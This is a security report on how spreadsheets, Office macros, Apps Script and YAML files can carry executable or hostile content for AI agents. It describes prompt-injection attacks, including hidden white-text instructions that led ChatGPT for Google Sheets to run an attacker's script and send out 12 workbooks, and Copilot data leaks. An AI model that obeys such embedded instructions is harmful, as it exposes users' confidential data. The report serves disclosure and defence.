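Administrators can instead block the requests, which doesn't depend on anyone reading a prompt. PromptArmor recommends restricting the relevant Excel features across the organisation and keeping outside data out of workbooks that contain confidential figures. Sheets functions can contact any address by default, but administrators on some paid plans can limit them to an approved list, according to Google's *Allow only certain external connections for Apps Script and Sheets*. The list has to exclude any site that fetches other addresses on request, as Bing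 did for Copilot. Restricting formulas also doesn't restrict scripts, and PromptArmor used a script in its attack on ChatGPT for Google Sheets, reported in May 2026.

PromptArmor notes that outside text can enter a workbook through free-text fields in customer databases, tools that turn incoming emails into rows, and vendor templates, as well as through pasted tables. Office's defences against malicious macros offer little help, since the dangerous material is plain text until the agent turns it into a formula.

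### CVE-2026-26144

On 10 March 2026, six days before Ramp's fix, Microsoft disclosed a cross-site scripting flaw in Excel, the same type of flaw that affected Open WebUI's profile pictures. Microsoft warned that an attacker could use it to make Copilot Agent mode, in which Copilot edits a workbook itself, send data out over the network (advisory reproduced in GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2026-26144*, 2026). It called this a "zero-click" leak, meaning that the victim would not have to click anything.

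The advisory doesn't explain how the data would leave, though an IMAGE formula is one possibility. Zero Day Initiative's *The March 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) calls the underlying bug simple and the attack fascinating, and predicts more like it. Its reviewer thought the leak would probably be limited to data the logged-on user could already read. For an agent working on behalf of a finance director, that could still include a lot of data.

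Published records disagree about how serious the flaw was. GCVE (2026) shows two scores side by side:

| | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Score out of 10 | 7.5 (high) | 4.7 (medium) |
| Does the victim have to do something? | no | yes |
| Loss of confidentiality | high | low |

Microsoft also rated the flaw "Critical", the top level on its own scale, which is separate from the score. Zero Day Initiative's reviewer noted that leaks rarely get this rating but agreed with it here.

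NVD's score fits an ordinary cross-site scripting bug, where the victim has to open something and the script can read only part of their data, while Microsoft's fits a script that can direct an agent. They may disagree about the victim's role because they differ on what counts as an action. Microsoft says Excel's file preview could not trigger the flaw, so a person or program probably had to open the workbook, and an agent might do that without a person.

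Some copies of the record mix the two assessments. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26144* (2026) shows NVD's score of 4.7 beside Microsoft's "Critical" rating. It also gives 6.5 as the score after adjusting for the available fix. The 6.5 comes from Microsoft's 7.5, since that adjustment can only lower a score. An administrator who sorted updates by the first number on that page would have put this one far down the list.

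Microsoft listed the flaw as not exploited and judged exploitation unlikely, and CISA recorded no exploitation on 11 March. Microsoft released the fix on the day of the disclosure, in an update to Microsoft 365 Apps for Enterprise that customers had to install. The advisory does not identify the route the data would take, so administrators who had already blocked IMAGE and WEBSERVICE still needed the update.

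## Office macros and spreadsheet scripts

An administrator who blocks every risky formula has still done nothing about the other kind of program a workbook can carry. In Microsoft Office, a macro is a program inside a document, usually one that does repetitive work. (In TeX, the same word means an abbreviation.) Most Office macros use a language called Visual Basic for Applications (VBA). This one adds totals to a short invoice in Excel:

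```
Sub AddTotals()
  Dim r As Integer
  For r = 2 To 4
    Cells(r, 3).Value = Cells(r, 1).Value * Cells(r, 2).Value
  Next r
End Sub
```

In each row from 2 to 4, the macro multiplies the quantity in the first column by the price in the second and writes the result in the third. Copying the formula `=A2*B2` down the third column would give the same totals.

A formula calculates a value for the sheet to display, and only a few functions contact anything outside the sheet. A macro can change any cell, and with a few more lines it can delete files or download and run a program. VBA's designers intended this, and a macro runs with the permissions of the person who opened the document.

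A macro is stored in its document, so anyone who forwards an invoice template also forwards its macros. Since 2007, Office has kept macros out of ordinary .docx and .xlsx files, and documents that contain them need a different extension, such as .docm or .xlsm. The older .doc and .xls files have the same extension with or without macros. Office also reserves certain names for macros that run as soon as the document opens, if macros are on.

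### Macro viruses and malware

In 1995 Concept became the first virus to spread widely through Word documents. When someone opened an infected document, Concept's macros copied themselves into Word's default template, and from there into documents the person saved later, but did little else.

The Melissa macro virus, which appeared in March 1999, spread by email. Its macro sent the infected document to the first 50 addresses in the victim's Outlook address book, so each recipient got a file from somebody they knew. The messages overloaded mail servers, and some companies shut theirs down.

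Office already showed a warning for documents with macros, and later versions kept macros off until the reader clicked a button labelled "Enable Content". Criminals responded by persuading readers to click it. *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, from the email security company Proofpoint, describes the usual method, in which a document appears to hold something important that the reader can see only after enabling macros. The macro then installs malware. The group behind the Emotet malware sent Word and Excel files of this kind in bulk.

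The button had the same weakness as Excel's DDE warning, since it left the decision to the person being deceived. Administrators could already remove that choice by blocking macros in all Office files from outside their network, but Sophos' *At last Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default* notes that Microsoft left this setting off by default.

### The mark on downloaded files

In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block VBA macros in files from the internet by default. Office recognises these files by the Mark of the Web, a label that Windows already attached to them.

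When a browser download or an email attachment arrives from the internet, Windows stores a small hidden note with the file. The note contains a number for the file's origin: 0 for the computer itself, 1 for the local network, 2 for a site the user or administrator trusts, 3 for the internet and 4 for restricted sites. Office blocks macros in a file whose number is 3 and allows them if it is 2. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* also explains the exceptions. Office still runs the macros in a marked file if any of these is true:

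- The file is in a folder that the user or administrator has marked as trusted.
- A publisher that the computer trusts has signed the macros.
- The organisation's policy allows them.
- The user had already enabled that file's macros before the change.

In all other cases, the reader sees a red banner with a "Learn More" button instead of an "Enable Content" button. "Learn More" leads to an explanation of the risk and instructions for unblocking a file. To run the macros, the reader has to find the file in Windows, open its properties and tick "Unblock". A criminal can still talk someone through those steps, but that takes more persuasion than getting them to click once inside the document.

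Sophos regretted that Microsoft had not gone further and let ordinary users remove VBA from Office. The interpreter remained on the computer, with a rule restricting its use.

The change reached users slowly, starting with preview versions on 12 April 2022. Microsoft suspended the rollout in early July and resumed it later that month after rewriting its guidance for users and administrators, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The main release followed on 27 July, and companies on the slowest update schedule got it in January 2023. The block applies only to Office on Windows, not to the Mac, phone or web versions.

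### How attackers responded

Proofpoint counted the email campaigns its researchers analysed between October 2021 and June 2022. Microsoft announced in October 2021 that it would turn off XL4, an older macro language found only in Excel.

| Type of attachment | Change in use, October 2021 to June 2022 |
|---|---|
| Office files with macros | down about 66% |
| Container files (such as ISO and RAR) and Windows shortcuts, together | up nearly 175% |
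| ISO files | up more than 150% |
| Windows shortcuts (LNK files) | up 1,675% |
| HTML files | more than doubled, from a low level |

A container file packs other files inside it, as a ZIP archive does. Computer Weekly reports that the number of campaigns using containers rose from about 70 in October 2021 to close to 200 in June 2022. The large percentage increase for shortcuts started from a small number. Even if all 200 campaigns in June had used shortcuts, only about 11 could have done so in October.

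The 66% fall mostly reflects criminals preparing for the block Microsoft had announced, though it is often treated as the effect of the block itself. The figures end in June 2022, a month before the block reached the main release of Office. The timing of criminals' move to other file types also supports this explanation. More than half of the 15 groups that Proofpoint saw using ISO files began after January 2022, and at least ten groups began using shortcuts from February, the month of the VBA announcement.

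The figures count campaigns, so they do not show how many people ran the malware. One large group could also change the figures a lot. For example, the use of XL4 macros jumped in March 2022, probably because the Emotet group was sending more messages, and fell again in April.

Criminals used containers to get around the mark. Windows marked the ISO file that the victim downloaded but not the spreadsheet inside it, so Office treated the spreadsheet as a local file and offered the old button. Many campaigns stopped using Office and instead put a program, or a shortcut that started one, in the container. Ireland's national cybersecurity centre described the same shift that June (NCSC, 2022). It also reported that criminals were replying inside stolen email conversations and sending HTML attachments that rebuilt a malicious file in the victim's browser.

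Files can also lack the mark in ordinary work. According to Microsoft, files that arrive through OneDrive's syncing program or that users open from a SharePoint site with "Open in Desktop App" don't have it. So if an AI agent saves a customer's macro workbook in a synced folder, a colleague's synced copy would lack the mark that triggers the block.

### ChatGPT for Google Sheets

Google Sheets' counterpart to VBA is Apps Script, which is based on JavaScript. A script can read and edit spreadsheets, contact websites and add windows or sidebars to the Sheets page. It runs with permissions the user has granted. Because it runs on Google's servers, antivirus software on the user's computer does not scan it.

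In spring 2026 OpenAI released an add-on that puts ChatGPT in a sidebar in Google Sheets, where it could write and run such scripts. PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks*, published on 25 May, describes an attack on it. The add-on had launched less than a month earlier and already had more than 185,000 downloads.

The attack began like the one on Ramp's agent, with instructions in white text in an imported table. When the user asked ChatGPT to help add the table's data to a confidential financial model, the instructions led it to run a script that the attacker controlled. The add-on's setting for approving edits did not apply to scripts.

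The IMAGE formulas in the earlier attacks had sent out one summary or one set of figures. A script could send whole workbooks and search them for its next target. The script first sent the financial model to the attacker's server. The model contained a link to a budget spreadsheet, so the script copied that too, looked for links in the copy, and continued until it had taken 12 workbooks. Pressing the stop button in the sidebar did not stop a script that was already running.

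PromptArmor also showed that a script could imitate ChatGPT. In one demonstration, the script covered the real sidebar with a page from the attacker's site. This page could edit the spreadsheet as the real sidebar did while recording everything the user typed, and it could prompt the user to "reconnect" other applications. In another, the script opened a pop-up that prompted the user for a password.

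The add-on's listing on the Google Workspace Marketplace shows the permissions that make this possible. Users allow ChatGPT to view and manage the spreadsheets in which they have installed it, and to display and run third-party web content in sidebars and prompts. The first permission seems narrower than the access PromptArmor describes, in which the script took 12 workbooks from across the user's account. PromptArmor does not say whether the add-on was installed in all of them. OpenAI last updated the listing on 31 May, after the attack became public, so the permissions may have been wider before.

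A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, objected that the attack had deceived the user, not the model, because the user in the demonstration asked ChatGPT to follow the step-by-step workflow in the imported sheet. The objection has some force, since this request made the attack easier than a plain request for a summary would have, and PromptArmor does not report how often the attack works with other wording. But the user wanted help updating a financial model, could not see the white text, and had no way to know that the workflow included a script.

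### OpenAI's fix

PromptArmor emailed its findings to OpenAI on 8 May and received an automated reply. It wrote again on 12 and 18 May, heard nothing more, and published a week later.

Max, from OpenAI's security team, wrote in the Hacker News discussion that the company had overlooked the report because of a gap in its process for handling disclosures. OpenAI had since removed the model's ability to generate Apps Script code, which "should eliminate the risk" to the add-on's users. It was also reconsidering how it isolates the add-on and reviewing similar features in its other products.

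PromptArmor described an outside script, and OpenAI described code that the model generates. The two accounts are consistent if the model's code started the outside script, though neither company says it did.

OpenAI could have tried to recognise malicious scripts, or the hidden text that asked for them. Like Microsoft in 2022, it removed a capability instead, and neither company's change depends on telling a good program from a bad one. For macros and scripts, Rice's theorem rules out a perfect test of that kind. The two changes still differ in several ways:

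| | Microsoft's block, 2022 | OpenAI's change, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | VBA macros in files from the internet | Apps Script written by the model |
| What it depends on | the mark on the file | nothing, because it applies to every spreadsheet |
| Who can undo it | the user for one file, an administrator for many | OpenAI |
| What it left open | unmarked files and other file types | formulas and edits that hidden text can still influence |

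Microsoft's rule would not have helped in Google Sheets because there was no downloaded program to mark. OpenAI's change works wherever the hidden instructions came from, but it also stops ChatGPT from writing scripts for users who have good reasons to want them.

About 27 years passed between Concept, the first macro virus, and the main release of Microsoft's default block on macros. OpenAI acted soon after the attack became public, but its decision was easier because its add-on was only a month old. Companies had been building their work around Office macros for decades, and Microsoft had to pause its rollout of the block even after giving five months' notice.

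The attackers' move to ISO files suggests that the ChatGPT add-on's other capabilities, such as writing formulas, deserve the same attention.

Far more people now depend on the fix, as the Google Workspace Marketplace showed more than three million installations in November 2026, up from about 205,000 in early June. PromptArmor had complained that OpenAI's documentation did not mention the model's ability to run scripts or the danger of hidden instructions. The July 2026 version of OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* warns that VBA and macros "may not be fully supported" and advises users to check the results. It still does not mention Apps Script or hidden instructions, so users cannot learn from it that the capability existed or that OpenAI removed it.

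### Macros in agents' own tools

Some agents also run macros routinely. Anthropic publishes "skills" for Claude, which are folders of instructions and helper programs for particular kinds of task. The spreadsheet skill it offered in January 2026 has Claude create and edit workbooks with the Python library openpyxl. This library can write formulas but cannot calculate them, so a finished workbook would contain formulas without results.

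To fill in the results, the skill requires Claude to run a script called recalc.py on every workbook that contains formulas. The script uses LibreOffice, a free office suite, and works in four steps:

1. It checks whether LibreOffice's settings folder contains a particular macro and, if not, writes it there.
2. It starts LibreOffice without a window, opens the workbook and runs the macro.
3. The macro recalculates every formula, saves the workbook and closes it.
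4. The script searches every cell for error codes such as `#REF!` and returns a list, so that Claude can correct the formulas.

This macro is much safer than one that arrives in an email because it comes with the skill and its text is fixed, so a stranger cannot change it by sending Claude a workbook. By default, LibreOffice blocks unsigned macros stored in a document, and the script does not change that setting.

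LibreOffice still calculates every formula in a workbook it opens, including any that came from a stranger. For reading data, the skill recommends pandas, another Python library, which reads the stored results without calculating anything. An agent that only summarises a supplier's price list can therefore avoid running the formulas, but one that follows the skill's instructions to correct a single formula in the list will run them all. The instructions do not discuss this difference, so the danger depends on which files and web addresses LibreOffice can reach where Claude runs it.

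A later version of the skill, listed in Smithery's directory of agent tools, still has LibreOffice compute every formula and rewrite the workbook. Other developers have made the same choice. The *minimax-xlsx* page on skills.sh describes a spreadsheet skill that sets up a LibreOffice macro the first time it runs, and Nous Research's Hermes agent recalculates workbooks through LibreOffice without opening a window.

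Gen Agent Trust Hub's *xlsx* (2026), an automated scan for dangerous behaviour in a third party's spreadsheet skill, rated the skill safe because its macro has fixed text and the skill needs the macro to do its job. The scan also noted that the macro stays in the user's LibreOffice folder after the script finishes.

ClawHub flagged a Word skill that installs a macro to accept tracked changes, partly because an installed macro can affect later uses of LibreOffice. But the skill put the macro in a separate LibreOffice profile in a temporary folder, so the user's everyday copy of LibreOffice would not normally load it. The skill also compiled a small C program that could change how other software behaved while it ran, which is a better reason for concern.

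## YAML files and the loaders that build objects from them

YAML is the odd case among the six kinds of format. It has no loops, conditionals or arithmetic, so it is not Turing-complete. Attackers have still used YAML files to run code on servers, because some of the software that reads them lets a file's author choose functions and objects already on the machine.

People use YAML for settings and other structured data that they edit by hand. A program reads it through a loader, a function that turns the text into values in memory. This file describes a print job:

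```
paper: A4
copies: 2
colour: no
size: !!python/tuple [210, 297]
```

Loaders infer most types from the text. PyYAML, the usual YAML library for Python, reads `A4` as text, `2` as a number and `no` as the value false. The inferred type is sometimes wrong, for instance when `no` is the country code for Norway. YAML therefore has tags, labels that start with an exclamation mark and state a value's type. For example, `!!str no` keeps the word as text. The tag on the last line of the file is specific to Python and marks the value as a tuple, a kind of list that cannot be changed once created.

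PyYAML has several loaders, and two of them give different results for this file:

| Loader | Result |
|---|---|
| `full_load` | the text A4, the number 2, the value false, and a tuple of 210 and 297 |
| `safe_load` | an error about the unknown tag, and no data |

If the author deletes the tag, both loaders return the same values, and the size is an ordinary list. The second loader is a safe loader, which can produce only plain values such as text, numbers and lists.

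A tuple is harmless, but Python-specific tags can represent any Python object, according to the library's description in Socket's *PyYAML*. This lets a programmer save an object to a file and later rebuild it, a step called deserialization. To rebuild an arbitrary object, an unrestricted loader looks up whatever the tag names and calls it with values from the file. A typical Python, Ruby or Java installation contains thousands of classes and functions, and some of them start programs or write files. The file's author can make the loader run one of these by naming it in a tag, without writing any code.

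An unrestricted loader gives a YAML file nearly every capability of the program that reads it. Checking for tags would catch dangerous files much more reliably than checking for loops or endless recursion, which would miss them every time. A safe loader has the tag check built in.

Safe loaders do not fix an older problem with nested references. YAML lets one part of a file refer to another by a short name, and an author can nest these references so that they expand like the "billion laughs" file. In 2019 the developers of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, fixed a flaw of this kind, CVE-2019-11253, which let users exhaust the server's memory or processor.

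### Pickle

Pickle, Python's own format for saving objects, makes the danger easier to see because a pickle file consists of instructions. Python runs them on a small stack machine, much as Ghostscript does with PostScript. To store the list [6, 7], the file contains instructions to put an empty list on the stack, put 6 on top, append it to the list, do the same with 7, and stop. The machine can't repeat or skip instructions, so it goes through the file once from start to finish. But one instruction fetches a function by name, and another calls it with values from the stack. Python's documentation therefore warns never to load a pickle from an untrusted source.

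For years AI developers exchanged trained models as pickle files, because PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, saves models in that format. In January 2025 PyTorch 2.6 changed its default so that `torch.load` accepts only a model's numbers and a short list of other types. That release also fixed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw in earlier versions that could let a model file run a stranger's code even when the developer had chosen this restricted mode.

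### Ruby on Rails

The web framework Rails accepted requests in XML, and a label in the XML could mark a value as YAML. Rails passed that value to Ruby's YAML loader, which built whatever objects the sender had named. This let a visitor with no account run code on a site, even if its developers had never used YAML.

Rails' developers disclosed the flaw, CVE-2013-0156, on 8 January 2013 and released fixed versions for four release series. The fixed versions no longer converted YAML inside XML by default, as Rails had done for about six years.

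Later that January, somebody uploaded a package to RubyGems.org, the public archive of Ruby software, and the package's YAML description file ran code on the archive's server. The operators took the site offline and checked the packages for tampering. By May, attackers were using the Rails flaw to add unpatched servers to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

The Rails update closed one route to the loader but didn't change the loader itself. Ruby 2.1 added a safe loader in December 2013, but programmers had to call it explicitly. `YAML.load` kept building arbitrary objects until Ruby 3.1, released in December 2021, almost nine years after the Rails disclosure.

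### PyYAML

Starting with the library's first releases in 2006, PyYAML's `yaml.load` accepted every Python tag. The developers warned in the documentation that the function was as powerful as pickle, and they offered `safe_load` as an alternative. Many programmers used `yaml.load`, which had the shorter name.

CVE-2017-18342, published in June 2018, listed the unsafe default of PyYAML's `yaml.load` as a vulnerability. The maintainers released a version with a safe default that month but soon withdrew it. Version 5.1, released in March 2019, was a compromise. Programs that called `yaml.load` without choosing a loader got a warning and the new full loader, which was meant to support most Python types without letting a file run code.

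Researchers found a way to run code through PyYAML's full loader (CVE-2020-1747), and the fix in version 5.3.1 was incomplete. Version 5.4 fixed the remaining vulnerability (CVE-2020-14343) in January 2021. Since version 6.0, released that October, a program that calls `yaml.load` has to name a loader.

The full loader's developers had to separate dangerous Python tags from useful ones, much the same task the LaTeX filter developers faced. `safe_load` avoids this task by rejecting all Python tags, and neither flaw affected it.

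### SnakeYAML and js-yaml

In SnakeYAML, the standard YAML library for Java, a tag could name any Java class available to the program, and the loader would create an object of that class. This behavior was listed as a vulnerability, CVE-2022-1471, in December 2022. Version 2.0, released in February 2023, refused such tags by default, after the library had accepted them for about 14 years.

SnakeYAML's maintainer objected that the report described intended behaviour. The maintainer argued that most programs use YAML for their own settings, so the person who writes the file already controls the program, and that developers who handled strangers' files could choose the safe option. That is a fair description of a settings file on a company's own server, but it covers fewer cases as people start to share such files. This approach also relies on the developers least likely to know that a settings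 file can build objects.

JavaScript's js-yaml library made the same change two years before SnakeYAML. In version 3, `load` accepted tags that create JavaScript functions, but `safeLoad` did not. According to js-yaml's *Changelog* (2021), version 4.0.0 moved the function tags to a separate package on 3 January 2021. It also removed the functions with "safe" in their names, because the ordinary ones were now safe.

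| Software | What built arbitrary objects by default | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Ruby on Rails | YAML inside XML requests | about 6 years, to January 2013 |
| Ruby | `YAML.load` | about 18 years, to December 2021 |
| PyYAML | `yaml.load` | about 13 years, to March 2019 |
| SnakeYAML | a loader with standard settings | about 14 years, to February 2023 |

Programs that pin old versions of these libraries keep the old defaults, so the dates mark when new installations became safer.

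### Agent definition files

Several frameworks for building AI agents use YAML files to define the agents themselves. PraisonAI, which runs teams of agents, presents this as the way to use it without writing code. A definition along the lines of its example looks like this:

```
framework: praisonai
topic: "Add 25 and 15"
agents:
  adder:
    role: Calculator
    goal: Give the correct sum
    instructions: "Use the add_numbers tool"
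    tools:
      - add_numbers
```

The tool `add_numbers` is a Python function in a second file, `tools.py`, which PraisonAI finds automatically if it is in the same folder. The command `praisonai agents.yaml` then starts the agent.

Pydantic AI has a similar format, in which a file specifies the model, its instructions and capabilities such as web search. Pydantic's *Agent Specs* recommends it for letting non-developers configure agents and for sharing configurations across teams. Microsoft's Agent Framework also accepts definitions in YAML or JSON, and Microsoft's *Declarative Agents* lists easier sharing among the benefits. These uses make the SnakeYAML maintainer's assumption less safe, because the operator may never have met the author of a shared file.

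An agent definition file from a stranger is risky even if the loader has no flaws. The stranger can write the agent's instructions directly in the `instructions` field, without prompt injection, and can choose its tools in the same file.

### CVE-2026-39890 in PraisonAI

A critical advisory on 8 April 2026 described a flaw in PraisonAI's loader. MITRE's *CVE-2026-39890* (2026) attributes the flaw to the `loadAgentFromFile` method, which used js-yaml without disabling the tags that create functions. An attacker could upload a crafted agent definition through PraisonAI's API, and the server would run the attacker's JavaScript. The flaw scores 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and the record lists every version before 4.5.115 as affected.

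The score is for an attack that needs no login. According to the longer advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-462* (2026), this is the case only if the operator has left the API unprotected. Otherwise, the attacker needs an account that can upload agent definitions. As a fix, the advisory recommends loading the file with a schema (js-yaml's term for a set of permitted types) that leaves out functions.

There is good reason to doubt that the flaw worked as described, mainly because the advisory does not give the js-yaml version. Version 4 had been out for more than five years by then, and its `load` rejects function tags unless a developer installs a separate package and turns them on. The flaw would therefore need version 3 or that package. The advisory's wording is inconsistent about the version. One of the schemas it suggests exists only in version 3, but it also describes `safeLoad` as belonging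 to "an older version", which would make sense only if PraisonAI used version 4.

Using js-yaml version 3 would not be enough to show that the attack works either, because its function tag creates a function without calling it. In the version 3 documentation's warning example, the harmful function runs only later, when the program converts the loaded object to text. The advisory's demonstration file defines a function, but the advisory doesn't identify anything in PraisonAI that would call it.

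The flaw may also be recorded against the wrong software. The advisory locates it in a TypeScript file, but the databases list it under PraisonAI's Python package. PraisonAI also has a TypeScript package, and GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Praisonai package* (2026) has nine entries for it, but none for this flaw. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting praisonai package* (2026) gives 4.5.114 as the fixed version, but MITRE lists that version as vulnerable.

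CISA's entry lists a proof of concept, but its exploit link leads to the project's own advisory, so the entry is not independent evidence. The project did accept the report and publish it as critical. It remains unclear whether anyone could run code this way until someone identifies the js-yaml version and shows what calls the function. Operators should still update, because the evidence for PraisonAI's other YAML flaws is stronger.

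### The same mistake in docling-core

A better-documented case of the unsafe-loader mistake is in docling-core, part of the Docling software that converts PDFs and other documents into structured text for AI models. Docling is an extractor, a tool that should make a stranger's file safer to read. Its library can also save a converted document as YAML and load it again with `load_from_yaml`, which used PyYAML's full loader.

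MITRE's *CVE-2026-24009* (2026) describes a flaw in docling-core from version 2.21.0 up to, but not including, 2.48.4. The flaw is in the function that loads Docling's saved YAML, so a hostile PDF would not have been enough to exploit it. Untrusted YAML could run code only if the computer also had a PyYAML version older than 5.4, the release that had repaired the full loader five years earlier. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24009* (2026) lists a severity of 8.1, with high attack complexity, and CISA recorded no exploitation when it reviewed the flaw in January 2026.

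The developers replaced the full loader with the safe one, which avoids the flaw in any version of PyYAML. Users who could not update docling-core could fix the problem by updating PyYAML instead. The flaw could be exploited only if an application used an old version of PyYAML and passed strangers' YAML to one particular function, so probably few systems were exposed. The case still shows how an application's safety can depend on the version of a library that its users never chose.

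Agents often write short scripts to read files, and a script that calls PyYAML has to choose a loader, so an agent can recreate this situation in a few lines. `safe_load` returns the same values from an ordinary settings file as an unsafe loader does, so the agent loses nothing by using it for such files.

### When plain values run commands

A safe loader guarantees only that the loaded values are plain data. The program can still use them dangerously, as happened in PraisonAI's next critical flaw.

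PraisonAI can run workflow files, which list the steps of a job in YAML. If a file declared its type as `job`, its steps could contain shell commands, lines of Python or the name of a Python script, and PraisonAI ran them without checking or isolating them or asking the user. MITRE's *CVE-2026-40288* (2026), published on 14 April, also rates this flaw 9.8. PraisonAI fixed it in version 4.5.139, and in version 1.5.140 of the companion package `praisonaiagents`. The commands were ordinary text in ordinary fields, so `safe_load` would have returned them without an error.

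Workflow files are also normally used to run commands. GitHub Actions, which tests and publishes software automatically, reads YAML files with a `run` field for shell commands, and its users know that these files are programs. The danger comes when somebody runs a workflow file thinking it only contains settings. MITRE names shared repositories, servers that build software automatically, and systems with several customers as the most likely places for an attack. An agent that edits a workflow file in a shared repository is writing commands for another machine, regardless of the limits on its own.

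In a third flaw, PraisonAI took the location of a Python module of tools from a YAML setting and ran the module to load it. Snyk's *Unsafe Dependency Resolution Affecting praisonai package* (2026) credits Kai Aizen with finding the flaw, CVE-2026-47398, and recommends version 4.6.38. The YAML contained only a path, but as with the unsafe loaders, the file's author could choose which code the program ran, this time after the YAML was loaded. Snyk also lists a later flaw, in which the function that runs Python from workflow files checked the code too weakly.

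| PraisonAI flaw | What the YAML contained | Would a safe loader have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-39890 | a tag that creates a function | yes, if the flaw worked as described |
| CVE-2026-40288 | commands in ordinary fields | no |
| CVE-2026-47398 | the location of a Python module | no |

According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3511*, PraisonAI's network interface for queuing jobs had no login, so anyone who could reach it could submit a complete agent definition in YAML. They did not need to exploit a flaw in how PraisonAI handled the file. The attacker chose the prompt and the tools, and the job ran inside the operator's process, with access to the operator's files and the keys to paid AI services. The same interface let the attacker list everyone else's jobs.

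## Which of these formats AI agents read and write

The PraisonAI flaws mattered because agent software routinely loads YAML files. How much the other formats matter depends on how often agents handle them and whether the agents' tools run the files or only read them.

### Evidence for each format

The best evidence of AI use is for office files. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) cites a February 2025 Pew Research Center survey of US workers who use AI chatbots in their jobs. About half had used one to draft or edit documents, and 40% had used one to summarise information from documents. These figures cover documents in general and count people who used a chatbot, not files that an agent opened.

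Products suggest the same. Willison reports in *simonw/claude-skills* that when a programmer asked Claude which skills it had, it listed four, for Word, PowerPoint, Excel and PDF files. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer add-ins that edit a spreadsheet while the user has it open.

Agents work less with macros. Claude for Excel accepts .xlsm workbooks, which can contain macros, but Anthropic lists macros and VBA as unsupported. In 2026, ChatGPT's add-on for Google Sheets lost its ability to write scripts. The main exception is the fixed macro that some agents' spreadsheet skills run in LibreOffice to recalculate a workbook.

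YAML is common in the software around the model. PraisonAI and other frameworks use it for agent definitions, and a skill's instruction file can open with a YAML header. For example, the header of the catalogue entry *Create, repair, and recalculate spreadsheet workbooks without breaking formulas* records the skill's author, source and category. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on spreadsheet tasks and used YAML files for the settings of its own test agent. In these cases a program reads the YAML, and the model may never see it.

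SVG and Mermaid mostly go the other way, from the model to the user's browser. Researchers have found flaws in ChatGPT, Open WebUI, Cursor and Microsoft 365 Copilot, all of which rendered one or both formats in their replies at the time. These findings don't show how many replies contain such drawings.

The evidence that agents read and write LaTeX is limited. In the documented cases, people typed LaTeX into websites such as equation previewers and Indico, and no agent was involved. Agents that help write scientific papers probably compile LaTeX often to check the finished pages, but this is a guess based on the nature of the work.

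PostScript reaches agents indirectly, when an image library starts Ghostscript, as several did in Yibelo's tests.

| Format | Do agents read it? | Do agents write it? | Program that executes it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word and PowerPoint files | common, usually as extracted text | common | Office, if the file has macros | Li; Willison |
| Spreadsheets with formulas | common, usually as extracted text | common | Excel, Google Sheets or LibreOffice | Anthropic; Yen and colleagues |
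| Office macros and Apps Script | yes, in the sense that they read workbooks that contain them | not in Claude for Excel, and no longer in ChatGPT for Google Sheets | Office, LibreOffice or Google's servers | Anthropic; OpenAI |
| YAML | yes, usually through the agent's software | possible | an unrestricted loader, or a program that acts on the values | Yen and colleagues; PraisonAI; Pydantic |
| SVG and Mermaid | possible | yes, in chat replies | a browser | Embrace The Red; GCVE |
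| TeX and LaTeX | likely in research tools | likely in research tools | a TeX engine | none that measures agents |
| PostScript and EPS | indirectly, through image libraries | not established | Ghostscript | Yibelo |

Only the first two rows are based on usage figures or tests of many agents. How often agents handle the other formats has not been established, and they may do so often.

### Live formulas or fixed values

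Benchmarks show what people now ask spreadsheet agents to produce. *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* (2026) contains 321 business tasks, such as completing a financial model, repairing a faulty one or drawing a chart. On average, a workbook has 11.8 sheets and the agent has to change 593.5 cells. The agent works through a command line in a container without network access, with LibreOffice and the Python library openpyxl installed.

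Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models tested, filled in 89.69% of the required cells correctly in the financial modelling tasks, but got the whole workbook right in only 34% of them. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores are a better guide to the size of the tasks than to what agents can do now.

The benchmark can't show whether agents write live formulas, because it compares the computed value of each cell with an expert's workbook. A typed 24 counts as a match just like a formula that gives 24.

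MBABench does check for formulas. It penalises fixed numbers where a formula belongs, because managers would later change assumptions such as the growth rate. Yen and colleagues gave more than 18 agents complete finance tasks from modelling competitions and a training course. In one task, the agent models the takeover of a fictional company and works out the investor's return over ten years. The median reference solution has about 2,600 cells and 933 function calls. A language model does the grading, and its verdicts were 92% accurate against 408 expert judgments.

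The agents wrote many formulas. ChatGPT Pro built named tables and lookups, and Claude for Excel often wrote formulas so long that they were hard to check. But they also pasted in fixed values. In a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows, the web version of Claude calculated the results elsewhere and filled the output columns with the correct numbers. In another task, Claude for Excel entered an entire financial model as fixed values, so changing the number of orders or the price would not update 2019 revenue.

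The Claude and ChatGPT add-ins for Excel both tended to do this, especially on harder tasks. Yen and colleagues base this finding on experts' inspection of the workbooks, which doesn't show how often it happens.

Fixed numbers are bad practice in finance where a formula could calculate the value, but they are the safest thing an agent can write, because a number does nothing when someone opens the file. An agent that follows professional standards therefore writes more formulas. Most of these do harmless arithmetic, but a user who expects hundreds of new formulas is less likely to notice one that contacts a website.

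Agents also run formulas while they work. In the test agent that Yen and colleagues built, LibreOffice recalculated the workbook after every edit to a cell or formula. When Claude changes a value inside Excel, the cells that depend on it recompute without a separate step, according to Anthropic's newer documentation.

### Reading without running

An agent that only needs to know what a file contains can usually avoid running any code in it. Modern Office files are ZIP archives of XML files, so an extractor can unpack one and copy out the text without starting Office. Markitdown, a Microsoft extractor that turns documents into plain text for language models, can read .xlsm workbooks, according to Smithery. An agent can therefore get the figures from a stranger's macro workbook without running the macros.

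Developers can instead convert each page to a picture and have a model look at it. Text extraction is the usual method, and Li found it roughly a hundred times cheaper. In *Beyond the Editing Canvas*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that Claude's published document skill extracts text with openpyxl for Excel files, the converter pandoc for Word files and markitdown for PowerPoint files. They also traced how 16 popular open-source AI projects read Office files and found that most relied on the same few extractors, with four using markitdown.

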